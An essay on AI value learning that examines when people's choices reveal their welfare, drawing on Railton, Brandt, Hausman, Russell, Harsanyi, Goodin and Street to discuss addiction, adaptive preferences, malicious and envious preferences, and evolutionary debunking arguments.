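The simplest source of harmful desires is ignorance. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. His order shows that he wants milk, but it is misleading evidence of his underlying aim, which is to feel better. An observer who knows what Lonnie believes can work out that aim, but one who assumes Lonnie knows milk will make him worse will conclude that he likes milk more than he minds being ill.

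Addiction is harder to classify because smokers differ. *Adult Smoking Cessation* reports a national survey in which 67.7% of adults who smoked in the United States in 2022 wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried in the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. When smokers who want to quit buy cigarettes, their purchases reflect a craving rather than what they prefer on reflection. Nearly a third of smokers did not say they wanted to quit, and their purchases may reflect their preferences quite well. Wanting to quit also comes in degrees. *Associations of Cannabis Use, High-Risk Alcohol Use, and Depressive Symptomology* reports that only 33.1% of 7,044 daily smokers surveyed in Australia, Canada, England and the United States in 2020 wanted to quit "a lot". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished unwilling addicts, who do not want to act on their craving, from willing ones, who are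 content with it, but the two could have identical shopping records.

People also harm themselves because they care too little about the future. Gabriel mentions hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first stretch of delay and more gently afterwards. The usual formula is

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $A$ is the size of the reward, $D$ is the delay and $k$ measures impatience. Suppose $k$ is 1 and $D$ is in days. Offered £10 now or £25 in three days, the person values the £25 at only 6.25 and takes the £10. Ten days earlier, the same two rewards would have been worth about 0.9 and 1.8, so the person would have planned to wait. (Somebody who discounts by a fixed percentage a day never reverses in this way.) Both decisions reflect what the person preferred when making them. An observer who has recorded both must therefore decide which preference counts,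 and the record contains nothing to settle it.

People who steeply discount the future may show no reversal in their preferences until it is too late to be useful. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 they will greatly fear dying from lung cancer, but finds 60 too far away to worry about much. If this person smokes for decades without regret, each purchase is an accurate sign of a stable preference, but that preference is bad for them over their life as a whole.

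The wish to be hurt is a clearer case of a choice that accurately reflects a bad preference. A man who believes he deserves to suffer may refuse help precisely because it would do him good. He understands the consequences, and a machine that correctly inferred his aim and acted on it would help him suffer.

Adaptation to deprivation can change a person's behaviour alone or her preferences as well. A woman who never applies for skilled work may want it but know that nobody will hire her, in which case her behaviour does not reflect her preferences. Or the lack of openings may have led her to stop wanting it, in which case her behaviour does reflect what she now prefers.

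### When preferences are good evidence of welfare

Hausman and McPherson can accept all of these cases, because their evidential account relies on preferences only under certain conditions. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the conditions as Hausman later stated them. A choice is evidence of what is good for the chooser when:

- the person has true beliefs about the available alternatives;
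- the person is a competent judge of what is good for them;
- the person is choosing for their own benefit.

Hersch applies the conditions to a smoker much like the man with the daily packet. The smoker knows that she could stop and judges correctly that smoking is bad for her, but she carries on out of weakness of will. Her choice is poor evidence of her own good because it isn't aimed at it. On this account, the man's sincere statement that he wants to stop is better evidence of his good than his purchases are, because he is well informed when he makes it, his judgement is sound and he has his own benefit in mind. A minor objection is that a smoker who believes he can quit whenever he likes is probably wrong about his alternatives, given how few succeed.

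The requirement that people choose for their own benefit also excludes some admirable choices. Hersch describes a mildly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a famished stranger, and someone who drinks poisoned water because nothing else will convince the authorities that millions of people are about to drink it. A value learner would be right to ignore these choices when estimating what is good for the chooser, but it would be wrong to treat them as errors and prevent them. Any system that sorts behaviour only into good and bad evidence of the chooser's welfare risks making this mistake.

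A smoker who doesn't want to quit is a harder case for the account. She may know the risks and smoke because she thinks the pleasure is worth it, so the question is whether she is a competent judge. Hausman accepts that economists can't decide such questions without "some notion of what is good for people". He thinks platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse, but those two support opposite conclusions about whether smoking is good for her.

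Hersch asks why anyone who already has platitudes about what is good for people would need to look at their choices. His best answer is that the platitudes can be used to check people's choices in easy cases. If people choose well where everybody agrees on what is good for them, policymakers can trust their choices in similar cases where there is no such agreement, such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester. This is like testing a thermometer in ice water before using it on a patient. A value learner could sensibly use the same procedure, although someone would have to decide which cases are similar.

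Hersch's main objection is that other measures could pass the same test. Platitudes can also support relying on life satisfaction surveys, diaries in which people rate their feelings through the day, or life expectancy figures. When these measures disagree with choices, the evidential account gives no reason to favor choices. Engineers have a practical reason to use choices, since sales records and clicks are cheap and plentiful, but that is unrelated to how well they track welfare.

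In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) argues that when preferences are not good evidence of welfare, "there is little reason to satisfy" them, though he allows that rights and justice also matter to policy. If he is right, an unwilling addict's drug purchases give an AI little reason to keep supplying the drug.

### Brandt's and Railton's informed preferences

Defenders of the constitutive view rely instead on informed preferences, and two philosophers worked out the most influential accounts of what those are.

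Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a test that he called cognitive psychotherapy. He defined it as "confronting desires with relevant information, by repeatedly representing it", vividly and at an appropriate time (quoted in Sennett, *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*). The test allows only facts and logic. It excludes praise, blame, rewards, relaxation techniques and the authority of an expert, because any of these could introduce somebody's values. A desire counts as irrational if it would disappear under this treatment, and rational otherwise. Brandt then suggested replacing talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

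For the smoker, the test is whether he still wants to smoke after repeatedly and vividly imagining the state of his lungs at moments when this might affect him. If the desire fades, his cigarette purchases never showed what was good for him. If it persists, Brandt has to call it rational, and he admitted that some desires resist all such treatment because people learned them so firmly when they were young. Sennett thinks this admission is a serious mistake. By Brandt's definition, an alcoholic who has lost his family, his job and his friends has a rational desire to drink if knowing the facts doesn't remove it. Sennett thinks it is speculation at best to reply that the alcoholic doesn't fully appreciate the facts.

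Sennett suggests adding a category of desires that are neither rational nor irrational, because facts and logic have no effect on them. This seems right, and it fits addiction well. A craving may persist after someone learns the facts only because facts don't affect it, so its persistence is not a reason to satisfy it.

Railton avoids the problem by asking what a person's better-informed self would advise. He imagines A+, a version of person A who has full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances and makes no mistakes in means-end reasoning. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to step into A's position. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and how much he would dislike clear liquids, and would still want him to want them. The smoker's informed self would understand the craving without having to be free of it. He would know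 how often attempts to quit fail, and might want the smoker to ask for help now rather than rely on willpower.

On Railton's account, facts about Lonnie's constitution and situation make clear liquids good for him. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus, the imaginary adviser, would recommend them, but Railton doesn't think the adviser's wishes make anything good. This puts him closer to the evidential view than the phrase "informed preference" suggests.

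Railton also explains how a person's ordinary preferences could come to match their good without any ideal adviser. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he happens to buy a lukewarm 7-Up, drinks several more over the day, and wakes up feeling much better. After a few such trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. As a rule, it lets people know their own interests better than third parties do, but he warns that it becomes less reliable as the link between a choice and its bad results becomes less direct. People's wants can come to differ greatly from their interests without their noticing, and culture can instil wants that are bad for them. Railton notes that sugar consumption has kept climbing even in societies where people know it is a health hazard.

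This is probably the most useful part of Railton's theory for a value learner, because it indicates which choices to trust. People who try several mattresses or commuting routes quickly find out which ones suit them. But smokers get the pleasure within seconds and the cancer, if it comes, decades later, so they learn the wrong lesson from trial and error.

The philosopher David Enoch objects that people who think desires make things good have no reason to correct desires. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would always be right. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the taster cleanses their palate between flavours, even though no flavour is correct apart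 from the taster's liking. This is a good answer for matters of taste, but it is weaker for addicts, who usually know exactly what the next cigarette will be like.

### Self-destructive ends

Gabriel's Humean objection, that a fully informed person could still have any end, applies most directly to a man who wants to suffer. Learning more about pain would help him find more effective ways to suffer. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy might not change his desire, in which case the desire would count as rational on Brandt's account.

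Railton's appeal to an adviser may not avoid this problem, because the adviser is the same man with more information and may hate himself as much as before. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives a more general example, in which an informed self wants leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self. We would conclude that the adviser perversely wants the actual self to suffer, not that hard work is good for him. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for them, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

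Railton accepts part of the objection. He writes in a note that some people might need rather unappealing things to flourish, and that denying this would be wishful thinking. He would sooner call such desires morally or aesthetically bad than say they could never be good for anyone. This is reasonable for odd tastes, but less convincing for a desire simply for one's own life to go badly.

Some philosophers reply that reason also applies to ends. Gabriel attributes versions of this view to Kant, Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen. On this view, someone who neglects their health and friends to spend their life counting blades of grass is irrational, even if they know all the facts and reason perfectly about means. The view would also rule out self-punishment. But Gabriel points out that its supporters agree on little about which ends reason requires. A designer who adopted it would also be taking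 the standard from a theory of worthwhile ends, using people's choices only to fill in the details.

The evidential account deals more easily with the person who punishes himself. He isn't choosing for his own benefit, so his choices aren't evidence of what would benefit him. The practical difficulty is identifying him, since a man who refuses treatment because he thinks he deserves to be ill behaves just like one who refuses it because he dislikes the side effects.

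### What an observer can know about informed preferences

Gabriel writes that a designer would need to apply "a corrective lens or filter" to get from recorded choices to informed preferences, and that the method would then no longer be strictly empirical.

Railton acknowledges that giving a person more information and better powers of reasoning may change the very desires we are trying to measure. He replies that ordinary surveys have the same defect, because asking people to think about their preferences can alter those preferences. That reply is fair for small changes, such as telling Lonnie about dehydration, but less reassuring for full information. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. The informed self's taste for hard problems has little to do with what would make the labourer's life good.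 Railton asks what the informed self would want for the labourer rather than for himself, but Shemmer objects that the theory doesn't specify how to make this adjustment.

Sobel and Connie Rosati have argued that full information may not be possible. To compare every life open to them, a person would have to know how each one feels from the inside, and some points of view exclude each other. For example, it is hard to see how anyone could experience an event both as a lifelong believer and as a lifelong sceptic.

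Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asks what an observer could know about David, who is miserable in a foreign city and unaware of a music festival near his flat. If David already loves music, a friend could guess that his informed self would want him to go. But some people have never listened to music and would love it if they did, and an observer could not infer this from their present desires. Even if the observer knew that an informed David would become a fan, the actual David might feel nothing at the festival, and Zhuang doubts that going would then be good for him.

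*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* answers such objections by requiring only that people have accurate information about the options in front of them and reasonably consistent preferences, not complete knowledge. To estimate what such preferences would be, investigators can present people with hypothetical choices, ask factual questions to check that they understand the options, and track their eyes to see whether they looked at all of them. The result will often be a range, such as the lowest and highest prices someone would pay, and a range may be enough.

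One method it defends comes from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person sometimes chooses each, the method ranks neither above the other, unless the person demonstrably misunderstood the options. This caution is sensible but helps little with addiction. A smoker who buys a packet on 99 days and resists on the hundredth has chosen each option at least once, and he understood what he was buying each time.

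### Adaptive preferences

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which shrink to fit what a person can get. Elster meant a process that people neither choose nor notice, as distinct from deliberate self-discipline, in which someone sets out to stop wanting what they can't have. Since the fox doesn't want the grapes, a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping them from him. A machine that learned from the fox's behaviour would make the same error and never offer him grapes.

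Gabriel quotes Sen's remark that a person who has had a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone brought up in comfort. Such people may ask for less because they believe they are not entitled to hope for more, and an AI that responds to their preferences would then be acting on data that reflect entrenched discrimination. It could also deepen their disadvantage. Suppose a system divides ten hours of tutoring between two sisters according to how much each asks for, and one sister, raised by her parents to expect no education, asks for two hours. She gets two, falls further behind, and has even less reason to ask next time.

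Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes severely malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy. Brandt's and Railton's theories account well for this case, because the women lacked information and their views changed when they got it. Information may help less when someone already knows that other people live better but feels that such a life isn't for her.

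Sen and Nussbaum respond by basing the standard on capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, rather than on preferences. A woman who can't get enough food lacks an important capability whether or not she complains. Gabriel reports that measures of this kind have gained some acceptance across cultures. They also leave room for choice, because the aim is to make a good available, not to force it on anyone. Sen's well-known example is the difference between fasting and starving, since only the person who fasts could choose to eat.

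Critics reply that it can be insulting to call other people's preferences adaptive. In "Minds of Their Own" (2002), the philosopher Uma Narayan discusses women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who wear the veil and live largely in seclusion. She argues that these women, whom outsiders tend to see as dupes, dislike parts of the practice, value other parts, and comply as a considered bargain, knowing what they would lose by defying it. If she is right, their compliance is good evidence of which available option is best for them but poor evidence of what they would choose with more options. In 2009, Elizabeth Barnes made a related argument about the many disabled people who say that their lives go well. She objects to explaining this away as adaptation because people can also adapt to good and neutral things, so the dismissal assumes that disability makes a life worse, which is what the disabled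 person is denying.

Adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options, are hard for a machine to detect. A person content with little may have given up on having more, or may simply not need much. Their history can show that they had few options, but most people's preferences are partly shaped by the options they grew up with, so history alone doesn't show that a preference is bad for the person who has it.

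Correcting a preference can also leave people worse off. Hausman (2018) argues that paternalistic policies are justified only if they make people better off than if they were left to make their own mistakes, and that even this is not sufficient. He thinks a wise and well-informed older sister might pass this test, but questions whether governments can. A company that corrects its users' preferences would have to pass it too, with the added disadvantage that it may profit more from some corrections than from others.

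Trying to change other people's preferences can still be justified. *Shaping People's Preferences* points out that public health campaigns typically try to change what people want, not just help them get it. A smoker who wants to quit has little reason to object to a campaign that encourages him to do so. The women in Andhra Pradesh had not asked for clean water, so whoever sent the programme had to judge without their help that they needed it. That judgement was easy to defend because it concerned disease and hunger, and because the women could assess it for themselves once they knew more. A machine would have much less basis for a similar judgement that the veiled women in Old Delhi needed a different life.

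## Desires to harm other people

An observer could be misled by the smoker's purchases about what is good for him, but the woman who pays a lawyer to contest the bakery's licence is showing what she wants. She wants the family to fail and will be pleased if they do, so a better model of her biases would not change what an observer infers. If an AI should give her wish no weight, the reason is that fulfilling it would harm the family.

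Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, imagines a robot, Robbie, that serves only its owner, Harriet. If Harriet enjoys other people's suffering, Robbie will look for ways to hurt them and tell her about it. Making Harriet legally liable for Robbie's acts would mostly give Robbie a reason to avoid getting caught. Russell concludes that a machine has to consider other people's preferences as well as its owner's. But this protects the people Harriet wants to see suffer only if their preferences outweigh hers, because the machine still counts her preferences.

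### Six signatures on one objection

Suppose six neighbours sign an objection to the licence for a family's bakery. One of them runs a rival bakery and wants the family's customers. She would be just as happy if the family prospered in another town, so her motive is ordinary greed, which Russell separates from malice.

Another neighbour is a sadist, who wants the family to suffer and enjoys it when they do. Buhler's *Understanding Sadism* (2025) argues that some people do have such preferences, at least under some conditions. A spiteful neighbour wants to thwart the family whether or not he enjoys it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what others want, and Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes laboratory games in which people accept a loss to make someone else worse off. An envious neighbour minds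 that the family is doing better than she is. Wirt's *Humanomics, Envy, and Social Behavior* (2026) argues that envy requires feeling that one is in the inferior position, so she would presumably lose interest in the licence if her own business took off.

The fifth neighbour wants to punish the family for a debt they never repaid. The sixth believes that nobody should trade on Sundays. He has what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called an external preference, which is about what other people get or do, as opposed to a personal preference, which is about one's own life. Dworkin's category is wide, covering sadism, spite and envy, but also the wish that a friend should do well.

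The council's file records the same choice for all six signatories. One way to tell them apart is to ask what else would satisfy them. The rival would settle for the bakery moving across town, the creditor might settle for getting his money back, and the man who objects to Sunday trading would settle for the bakery closing on Sundays. The sadist and the spiteful neighbour would be satisfied only if the family were worse off.

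### A coefficient for caring

Russell represents such attitudes with a single number. If $w_A$ is A's own welfare and $w_B$ is B's, then A's overall utility is

$$U_A = w_A + C_{AB}\,w_B$$

The coefficient $C_{AB}$ measures how much A cares about B. It is positive for a friend, zero for someone completely selfish, and negative for someone who gains from B's losses, which Russell calls negative altruism. His machine maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. (This requires welfare units of the same size for different people, which Russell thinks a machine could estimate roughly.)

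Suppose an action lowers B's welfare by 10 units and leaves everyone else's own welfare unchanged. If each onlooker has a coefficient of −0.3 towards B, each gains 3 units.

| Onlookers | B's loss | Onlookers' gain | Total | Total with negative coefficients set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | +3 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | −10 | +12 | +2 | −10 |
| 10 | −10 | +30 | +20 | −10 |

With $n$ onlookers, B's welfare has a weight of $1 - 0.3n$ in the total. With four or more, the weight is negative, so the more the machine hurts B, the higher the total. Setting the negative coefficients to zero restores the weight to 1 for any number of onlookers.

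Even a single onlooker's enjoyment can change the decision. If the same action also saved the town 8 units, the total would be −2 without his enjoyment and +1 with it, so the machine would go ahead only if it counted his enjoyment.

In the book, Russell thinks it reasonable for designers to build in a "cautious" bias against negative altruism. He is blunter in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019): "Zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)".

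### Relying on the victims' stronger preferences

Some utilitarians would count desires to harm others without adjusting their weight. Chang (2000) sets out their case in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* before rejecting it. The philosopher R. M. Hare conceded that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the Jews' suffering, it ought to be satisfied. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that intense, and he regarded such examples as tricks to make utilitarians look monstrous. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who apply economics to law, likewise expect the sadist's gain to be smaller than the loss to others.

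This position is attractive to a designer because nobody has to list forbidden desires, and a genuine grievance that looks like spite still counts. It is also plausible when there is one attacker and one victim, since the suffering of being tortured surely outweighs the enjoyment of torturing.

It fails when haters far outnumber victims. Chang points out that, however mild the hatred and however great the suffering, the haters' combined gain exceeds the victims' loss if the ratio of haters to victims is large enough. Bernard Williams had imagined a prejudiced majority who dislike merely knowing that a small minority lives among them, so that the sum might favour removing the minority. An online audience can be large enough to have this effect without any intense hatred. If a million people watch a video that humiliates B, and each has a coefficient of only −0.0001, their combined gain is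 1,000 against B's loss of 10.

Hare's second reply was that people's ordinary moral principles are made for the situations they are likely to meet, so their intuitions about bizarre cases prove little. This is a reasonable defence of a theory meant for human beings, but a poor one of an objective meant for a machine. A machine that maximises a total will search for whatever raises it, including situations that nobody would otherwise have met.

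Amartya Sen's objection would hold even if victims' losses always outweighed the gains of those who harmed them. He compares two situations. In one, the government has taxed a rich person to help a poor one. In the other, it has let the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Each person's utility is the same in both situations, so anyone who looks only at utilities must rank the two equally.

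### Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi held that what is good for a person ultimately depends on that person's own informed preferences, which he called true preferences. But he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice when adding up people's preferences to judge what is good for society.

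He argues that utilitarians care about satisfying other people's preferences out of general goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality "has no claim for a hearing".

This argument is appealing, but it has a gap. Goodwill towards the woman is a reason to want her to be pleased, and goodwill towards the family is a reason to want them to prosper. Together these seem to support weighing her pleasure against their loss, as the original sum did. To justify giving her pleasure no weight instead of a small one, Harsanyi needs a further claim, that pleasure in someone's harm is the wrong kind of thing for goodwill to promote. Most people would probably accept that claim, but it is a moral one. Harsanyi partly acknowledges the difficulty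 in a note, where he writes that the philosopher Leonard Nelson had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a clear criterion, and leaves the problem for another occasion. He later made the moral premise explicit in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, where he judges preferences by two standards: the person's own informed preferences, and other people's "morally protected interests", which he takes from the norms of morality.

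Records of choices can't supply that premise. If a coefficient of −0.3 best fits the woman's behaviour, a machine that assumed zero would fit it less well and would have to attribute the lawyer's fees to something else, perhaps a hatred of the smell of bread. The machine should therefore learn her real coefficient and ignore it only when deciding what to promote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out more generally that expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

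*Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a forum post by a reader of Russell's book, objects that if law or ethics limits what a machine learns from behaviour, then behaviour is no longer the "ultimate source" of information about preferences, as it is in Russell's third principle. But that principle concerns only information, and behaviour may still be the best source of it. The first principle has to change instead, so that the machine's objective is to realise only the preferences that pass a moral test.

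### Goodin's laundering of preferences

In *Laundering preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin tries to avoid using an outside standard by looking within people's preferences themselves for grounds to exclude the nasty ones.

Goodin first distinguishes filters on inputs from filters on outputs. Rights are usually output filters, which block certain results after preferences are counted. Dworkin defended them as protection against decisions that probably won a majority because of external preferences. Goodin prefers to filter the inputs, because a government that counts the wish to degrade someone has already shown that person disrespect, even if a right then blocks the outcome. Designers have another reason to filter inputs. A rule against harming B leaves the negative coefficient in the machine's objective, so any harm to B that the rule doesn't cover still raises the objective's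 value.

Goodin offers five grounds for laundering. Two are that people's choices may misrepresent what they prefer, and that people may wish they did not have some of their preferences. Leaving out a desire on either ground serves the person's own preferences, but neither ground applies to the woman, who is well informed and content with her resentment. Reciprocal forbearance is more promising. She would not like her neighbours to act on their dislike of her, so she might agree to give up her meddlesome preferences if everyone else did the same. That could work among rough equals, but the majority in Williams's example has nothing to fear from the minority and so has little reason to agree.

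In his most ingenious argument, Goodin claims that a sadist gets more satisfaction from kicking a man than from kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity. Goodin concludes that the sadist's own desires imply a preference for public policy that respects human dignity, even though he demands the opposite. But the sadist could consistently want the law to respect everybody's dignity and the police to look away while he kicks someone. The woman's resentment also need not depend on the family's dignity.

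That leaves Harsanyi's appeal to sympathy, which Goodin treats as part of the logic of adding up preferences. Goodin concedes that these internal grounds may not exclude every preference people want excluded, and that excluding the rest would require principles independent of what anyone wants.

People also launder their own preferences when they have to argue in public. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers often said they would vote one way on public works and then voted another, because their concern for the community grew during the discussion. The woman would probably not tell a public meeting that she wants the family ruined. Designers who ask people in public what an AI should do will therefore hear less malice than they would find in bank statements, although some of the answers may be hypocritical.

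Kaplow and Shavell object to every such filter. They argue that a standard based on anything besides people's utilities will sometimes recommend an option that makes everyone worse off. Chang replies that people can be free to waive the protections that cover them. On his view, the family could still sell the woman their bakery if they liked her price.

### Preferences about how other people live

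Dworkin's objection to counting external preferences also applies to kind ones. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagines a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some citizens who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin regards counting their support as a form of double counting, because each swimmer benefits from his admirers' preferences as well as his own.

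Russell's model favors people whom others care about. If B has ten friends, each with a coefficient of +0.3 for B's welfare, each unit of B's welfare adds 4 to the total, so the machine would give 3 units to B rather than 10 to somebody with no friends. Setting only the negative coefficients to zero stops hatred from counting against unpopular people, but they still lose out to popular ones. Setting all the coefficients to zero treats everyone's welfare equally, but it ignores what people want for their children except where it affects the parents' own lives.

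Disgust is harder to remove. The majority in Williams's example find the minority's presence unpleasant, which lowers each majority member's own welfare, $w_A$. A machine could set every coefficient to zero and still count that distress in full. Williams asks whether such distress should count at all. A designer who thinks it should not must consider its source, and treat a man's discomfort at noisy neighbours differently from his discomfort at foreign ones. His payments don't show this difference, because he would pay to end either discomfort.

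### Envy and status

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that a general, unconditional wish to do great harm to other people is rare; envy, however, is common. Russell repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children in a flood. When Sachs said he must be terribly sad, the farmer replied that he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

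Russell adds two coefficients to his model, $E$ for A's envy of B and $P$ for pride, by which he means pleasure in being better off than B. Both apply to the difference between the two people's welfare, and A's utility becomes

$$U_A = (1 + E + P)\,w_A + (C - E - P)\,w_B$$

Envy and pride lower the weight on B's welfare just as malice would. Affection can also make them hard to detect from choices. Suppose Alice cares about Bob ($C = 0.5$) but envies him a little ($E = 0.25$). Her utility is 1.25 times her own welfare plus 0.25 times his, so she will give up one unit of her own for anything over five of his. An Alice who cared less ($C = 0.2$) and felt no envy would make the same choices. Removing the envy should leave a coefficient of 0.5 for the first Alice and 0.2 for the second, but a machine that had seen only their choices couldn't tell which Alice it was serving.

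If her envy rose to 0.6, the coefficient on Bob's welfare would be −0.1. A machine that replaced that coefficient with zero would ignore her affection as well as her envy.

Excluding envy would also affect many ordinary purchases. In 1977 the economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" for things that people value partly because others have less of them. Russell's examples include a house, an education, an Olympic medal and an accent. One person can rise in rank only if somebody else falls. Russell suggests giving pride and envy little or no weight, but he has doubts because they may be essential to self-esteem.

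His hesitation seems right. A runner who wants to win wants her rivals to lose, but she need not be glad if one of them breaks a leg, and the rivals accepted the risk of losing when they entered. Her ambition is acceptable because all the runners agreed to a set of rules, and no coefficient in the model represents those rules.

### Punishment that deters and punishment that only hurts

The neighbour with the unpaid debt may want to teach the family, and anyone watching, to honour their debts, or he may just want the family to suffer. The distinction matters because a filter that removed every wish to punish would discard something useful. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes. It also warns that a system trained to imitate people who retaliate even when they gain nothing from it could become vengeful. It lists telling the two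 kinds of punishment apart as an unsolved problem.

Some choices would help show whether a person wants the harm itself. Punishment can deter only if somebody finds out about it, so a man who pays to punish a stranger without the stranger or anyone else ever learning of it is not deterring anybody. A creditor who refuses full repayment and insists on the closure has shown that he wants more than the money. But records seldom include such choices, and a person may punish in secret out of a habit that generally deters. People also may not know their own motives. The Center cites a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which found evidence that people taking revenge do not consciously consider deterrence and sometimes act in ways that make no sense as deterrence, even if vengefulness evolved because it deters.

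Russell thinks policies aimed at deterrence and prevention could replace revenge and work equally well, provided that someone weighs the harm to the offender against the benefit to society. In his model, the machine would set the creditor's negative coefficient to zero and separately estimate how many future debts a penalty would protect. The penalty it recommended would therefore not depend on whether the creditor was public-spirited or bitter.

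Russell's method is probably the best available treatment of these desires, but it isn't neutral. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when their suffering deters nobody, and they believe this as a principle of justice, not out of a grudge. The method gives this principle no weight of its own, so a designer who adopts it takes a side in an old argument about what punishment is for.

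## Debunking arguments: when the cause of a desire undermines it as evidence

People may want wrongdoers to suffer because their ancestors did better when they retaliated. If that is the whole explanation, people would have this wish whether or not anyone deserves to suffer, so the wish hardly seems to be evidence that wrongdoers do. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meaning one that discounts a belief or desire as evidence because its cause does not depend on whether its content is true or good. Harsanyi and Russell needed a moral premise to set malice aside, whereas a debunking argument seems to require only the history of the malice, which scientists can study.

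### How a cause undercuts a desire

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines discovering that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) uses a similar pill, which makes people believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who learns that they took it no longer has a reason to hold the belief, but they shouldn't conclude that it is false. One species of baobab does grow wild in Australia. Epistemologists call learning about the pill an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support for a belief without supporting the opposite.

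On the evidential view, the same can happen to a desire. Let $G$ mean that a thing is good and $D$ that somebody desires it. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the thing is good, once we know about the desire:

$$\frac{P(G \mid D)}{P(\text{not } G \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid G)}{P(D \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}$$

Suppose something has a 0.5 probability of being good, and people are four times as likely to desire it if it is good than if it isn't. Learning that someone desires it then raises the odds that it is good to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. But if a pill would have produced the desire either way, the desire is equally likely in both cases and the probability stays at 0.5. It doesn't fall below 0.5, because the pill is no evidence that the thing is bad.

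Even suspecting that a desire has a cause unrelated to goodness weakens it as evidence that its object is good. Suppose a thing is equally likely to be good or not, and people desire it with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so observing the desire raises the probability that the thing is good from 0.5 to 0.8. Now suppose there is an even chance that the water contains a drug that makes everyone desire the thing. The probabilities of desire become 0.9 and 0.6, the ratio drops to 1.5, and observing the desire raises the probability that the thing is good only to 0.6.

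Asking more people doesn't help if their desires all have the same cause. Starting from even odds, three people whose desires have separate causes, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, give odds of 64 to 1. But if a drug causes a desire whether or not its object is good, the odds stay even after asking three million people who took it.

Debunking arguments are less of a threat to the constitutive view, which holds that desiring a thing makes it good. If so, the desire doesn't have to track an independent fact about what is good, and its history is irrelevant. On the informed-preference view, a desire's history matters only if people would lose the desire on learning where it came from.

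### Street's and Joyce's arguments against all values

Natural selection may have acted on everyone like the drug in the water. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that it has had a tremendous influence on people's evaluative attitudes, in which she includes desires and moral judgements. Across cultures, people tend to think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that deliberate harm calls for punishment. Creatures with these attitudes would leave more descendants than those that attacked their own young or rewarded their enemies.

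Street thinks natural selection shaped crude tendencies rather than finished moral opinions. One such tendency is a chimpanzee's sense that a threat to its offspring demands a response. In her view, these tendencies then influenced what people came to judge on reflection. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they ought to kill another man's children.

Street argues against realism about value, the view that some facts about what is good hold independently of anybody's attitudes. A realist has to explain how natural selection relates to those facts. If there is no relation, Street argues, then trusting evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. People can reflect on their values, but they can assess one value only by relying on others, which selection also shaped. Street compares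 this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

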